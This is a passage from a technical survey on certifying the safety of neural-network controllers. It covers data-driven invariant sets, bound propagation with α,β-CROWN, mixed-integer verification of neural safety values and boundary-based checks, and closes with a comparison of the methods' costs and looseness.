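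*Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (Strong, Kashani and colleagues, 2025) starts from recorded transitions, each from a state xᵢ to the next state F(xᵢ), and assumes a known Lipschitz constant L for F. One step therefore takes the ball of radius r around xᵢ into the ball of radius Lr around F(xᵢ), called the *image ball* here.

Suppose we cover a candidate set with balls around recorded states, and each ball has an image ball that contains the next state of every state in it. If every image ball lies inside the union of the original balls, the union is invariant, even if no ball maps into itself. Any state in the union belongs to some ball, so its next state is in that ball's image ball and therefore in the union.

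The set-based test doesn't need L_V because it compares positions directly. In the running example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.9x, the value V = 1 − x² and the bound of 2.1 on the slope of F give a composition constant of 4.2, so the value-based test needs five evenly spaced checks to cover S. The set-based test needs three balls of radius 1/3 with the same slope bound, and one ball with the true slope of 0.3.

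Strong and colleagues use this test to search for an invariant set. Their algorithm starts with the whole region in which the system is allowed to be and divides it into cubes. It matches each cube with the recorded state nearest to the cube's centre. The ball around that state has to contain the whole cube, so its radius is half the cube's width plus the distance from the centre to the recorded state. (Distance here is the largest coordinate difference, so the balls are cubes too.) The algorithm then compares the image ball with the union of all cubes that are still candidates:

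- If the image ball lies entirely inside the union, the cube stays.
- If it lies entirely outside, the algorithm discards the cube.
- If it lies partly inside, the algorithm splits the cube in half along every axis and tests the pieces. It discards cubes that are too small to split.

Discarding a cube shrinks the union, which can make other cubes fail, so the algorithm repeats the pass until nothing changes. Every remaining image ball then lies inside the union, so the union is invariant. The algorithm always stops, because the minimum size limits the number of cubes and a discarded cube never returns. If it started from the cubes inside a learned safe set, it would find an invariant part of that set.

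The result can be empty, especially if the data are sparse or L is large. Strong and colleagues prove that it is not empty if the system moves inward strongly enough. Suppose one step maps the box [−1, 1]ⁿ into a copy scaled by a factor λ below 1, and the data lie at the centres of the cubes. Let τ be half the minimum width of a cube. With enough data, the algorithm finds an invariant set that contains the box scaled by ρ, for any ρ with

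λ + Lτ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 − τ.

In the running example, λ is 0.3, so with L = 2.1 such a ρ exists if τ is at most about 0.23. For randomly placed data, 2τ replaces τ, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

Strong and colleagues tested the method on two systems with two state variables each. They compared random data with an earlier algorithm that chooses where to sample:

| System | Random samples | Area of invariant set | Chosen samples | Area of invariant set |
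|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 1.155 | 11,796 | 1.184 |
| Nonlinear | 10,000 | 3.286 | 2,178 | 3.467 |

The largest invariant set of the linear system has an area of about 1.19, so both algorithms found at least 97 percent of it. The nonlinear system's allowed region has an area of 4, and the figure for random data is the best result from any data set. Chosen samples work better because they lie at the centres of the cubes, which keeps the balls small.

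The proven sample requirements are much higher, because they allow for splitting every cube down to the minimum size. The nonlinear system with τ = 0.01 requires 40,000 chosen samples, or about 540,000 random ones for 95 percent confidence. The requirements also grow exponentially with the number of state variables, n, because each split produces 2ⁿ cubes. That is 4 cubes for two variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve.

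The method doesn't need equations, but without them L remains an assumption. The equations for the two examples give true constants of about 0.75 and 4.7, so the chosen values of L, 0.8225 and 5.728, are safe. Calculating L as L_x + L_u L_π again ignores any cancellation between the policy and the dynamics.

### Passing a whole region through the system

If engineers know the equations and the network weights, a computer can bound the next state, or its value, over a whole region. The simplest method is *interval propagation*, which passes a range of states through each operation in turn. In the running example, for x between 0.5 and 0.7, this method bounds 1.2x and −0.9x separately, so it puts the next state between −0.03 and 0.39. The true range is 0.15 to 0.21.

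*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each term depends on the state x by enclosing the network's output between two linear functions of x. Here the policy is linear, so the computer can combine 1.2x − 0.9x into 0.3x before it calculates the range. For a ReLU network the enclosure is looser, but splitting the region tightens it. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN works this way.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use α,β-CROWN to prove that one step maps a box into itself. Nonlinear systems rarely have box-shaped invariant sets, so the method first trains an invertible network to change the coordinates until a chosen box appears invariant. If the verifier confirms this, the corresponding curved set is invariant in the original coordinates. The method found invariant sets for all 45 test systems without changing their controllers. The baseline found none,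 but Song and colleagues had adapted it from a method for a related problem. The proof requires equations that the verifier can handle, and it covers only the states at the update times.

A verifier searches a bounded region, so the certificate also needs to check that the next state stays in that region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, gives a discrete-time condition that checks both this and the value at the next state. Without this check, the system could move to a state that V marks as safe but that the verifier never examined.

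### Exact checks of neural safety values

*Mixed-integer programming* uses a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU neuron to record whether it is active. Yang and colleagues use it to search for a state with V(x) ≥ 0 and V(F(x)) ≤ 0. If no such state exists, every marked state has a marked successor. Their condition doesn't check whether the successor stays in the search region, so the dynamics must keep it there. A similar search looks for failure states inside S.

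The search needs no grid or Lipschitz constant. For piecewise-linear dynamics, policies and constraints, it is exact apart from numerical error and the treatment of states with V(F(x)) = 0. The program counts these states as violations, so a system that can stay exactly on the boundary of S, like the braking car, would fail here too.

The difficulty is again the number of combinations of active neurons. Yang and colleagues use value networks with only 64 hidden neurons. They also penalise the network during training when neighbouring states activate different neurons, which leaves fewer linear pieces to search. They report that verifying even a fairly small network for a system with four state variables can take more than two hours.

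They obtained verified values for all nine of their tasks. Five of them show the range of results:

| Task | State variables | Time for final check | Safe states included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 s | 40% |

Of the states from which the policy stayed safe for 100 simulated steps, the last column gives the share that lie inside S. The robot arm has the most state variables but one of the shortest checks, partly because its dynamics are linear. However, it needed 15 rounds of verification, since the network had to be trained further after each failed check.

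For nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues fit a second neural network to the system, so the proof applies to that network and not to the original equations. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) build on this method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* and state that their guarantee assumes an exact model. They suggest covering the model error with a Lipschitz margin, such as the term L_V w from the error budget, which brings back L_V but not L_x, L_u or L_π.

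Clement and colleagues also changed the training to look for whole regions of violations, whereas Yang and colleagues look for individual counterexamples. On average over three runs, this raised the share of safe states included for the robot arm from 49 to 70 percent and cut the total time from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. For the pole on a cart, the share fell slightly, from 46 to 45 percent.

They also used one of their certificates in a safety filter for a small racing car. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the car with the filter never collided, while the car running only the fallback policy collided in four. The proof doesn't rule out collisions with obstacles, because in the verified model the free space on either side of the car's path stays constant, and obstacles change it.

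*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included tasks from Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Five or six of the competing programs found the counterexample in several cases that had one, but no more than three could prove the property in several cases where it held.

The Q-filter paper by Li and colleagues (not the team behind the drone race) extends the exact check to a function Q(x, u), which marks inputs as safe or unsafe at each state. A filter can then test a proposed input without predicting the next state. The verifier still needs the dynamics, because it has to prove that every state-input pair marked safe leads to a state where some input is also marked safe. A policy network proposes that input, so the verifier only has to check one input at each next state.

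Their network multiplies the outputs of two smaller networks, which adds quadratic constraints to the mixed-integer problem. During training, interval propagation gives an optimistic estimate of the best next value. If even that estimate is negative, the pair is a counterexample.

The tests covered four tasks with three to six variables, counting states and inputs. The verified sets ranged in size from 0.47 to 0.69, while an ordinary fully connected network ended with an empty set on every task.

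### Checking only the boundary

In continuous time, a system can't leave S without crossing its boundary, so a proof only has to show that the system never moves outward there. This isn't enough for a one-step test, because a sampled system can jump across the boundary from deep inside S. Continuous-time proofs also assume that the controller updates its input continuously.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact boundary condition for piecewise-linear values. In each linear region of a ReLU network, V has a constant slope w. If the system moves according to ẋ = g(x), then V changes at the rate w · g(x). S is invariant if and only if this rate is at least 0 at every boundary point, for each region through which the boundary passes. Where two such regions meet, the condition has to hold with both slopes.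 (The theorem assumes that V is 0 only on the boundary of S and that S has no isolated or infinitely thin parts.)

Their algorithm finds one region on the boundary, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it has found every boundary region. This works if the boundary is connected. An earlier exact method also had to examine combinations of regions that meet at a point, and m regions can have 2ᵐ − 1 combinations.

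The new algorithm can also prove that a certificate is wrong, by finding a boundary point where V falls. It settled all 24 test cases, confirming 17 certificates and refuting 7. The earlier method could confirm only 5. The systems had known equations and two to six state variables. Run times ranged from 4 seconds for two variables and 32 neurons to 8.6 hours for six variables and 24 neurons.

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, handle much larger systems by restricting the set to a *polytope*, a region with flat faces. They train the controller so that the system moves inward at every face.

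Boxes are too simple for many machines. Suppose a machine has position p and velocity v, both between −1 and 1. At p = 1 and v = 1 the position is still increasing, so the system leaves the box whatever force the controller applies. Adding the condition −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 1 cuts off this corner. If the controller applies the acceleration −2p − 3v, the smaller set is invariant:

- At p = 1, v is at most 0, so the position cannot increase.
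- At v = 1, p is between −1 and 0, so the acceleration is at most −1.
- At p + v = 1, the sum p + v changes at the rate −2.

The same check applies to the opposite faces. To automate such checks, Harapanahalli and Coogan add p + v as a third coordinate, which turns the polytope into part of a three-dimensional box. Linear bounds on the controller and interval bounds on the dynamics then show whether the system moves inward at each face. The method requires equations for the dynamics but allows bounded disturbances.

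For a Segway with three state variables and parameters uncertain by 2 percent, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method took 150 seconds. Another method, which samples the boundary, took 2,758 seconds but certified a set with about 100 times the volume. They suspect their set is so small because they fix its shape before training.

In another test, they took about 25 minutes to train a controller for a line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables. A grid with only two values per variable would already have 7 × 10¹⁶ points. The vehicles have simple dynamics and share one small control network, which responds only to a few nearby vehicles, so the result doesn't show that other systems with 56 variables would be as easy.

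### How the methods compare with the product bound

The methods differ in what engineers have to know, where they lose accuracy and what makes them expensive:

| Method | Knowledge of the dynamics | Main source of looseness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of constants | Next states at the checked states, L_x and L_u | Lost cancellation, and worst cases at different states | Number of checks |
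| Comparing sets | Recorded transitions and L for F | One constant for all of F, and distance from the data | Number of cubes |
| Mixed-integer search | Piecewise-linear equations, or a fitted network with an error bound | Error of the fitted network | Combinations of active neurons |
| Interval and linear bounds | Equations that the software can bound | Wide bounds over large regions | Splitting regions |

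When a fitted network replaces unknown equations, bounding its error from data usually still requires a Lipschitz constant for the real system. Comparing sets uses such a constant directly, without a model. If the equations are known exactly and the networks are small, a mixed-integer search can prove invariance without any Lipschitz constant.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the system. Comparing sets drops L_V, but this doesn't improve accuracy if V is the distance to the edge of S. Bounding F as a whole can improve it a lot when the policy strongly counteracts the dynamics, as in the running example.

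The running times above don't show which method is fastest. The studies used different systems and computers, and some of the times include training while others cover only the proof. None of the studies ran a one-step test with the product bound on the same task. A fair comparison would need to use the same dynamics, value and policy for every method, and measure both the certified set and the total time.
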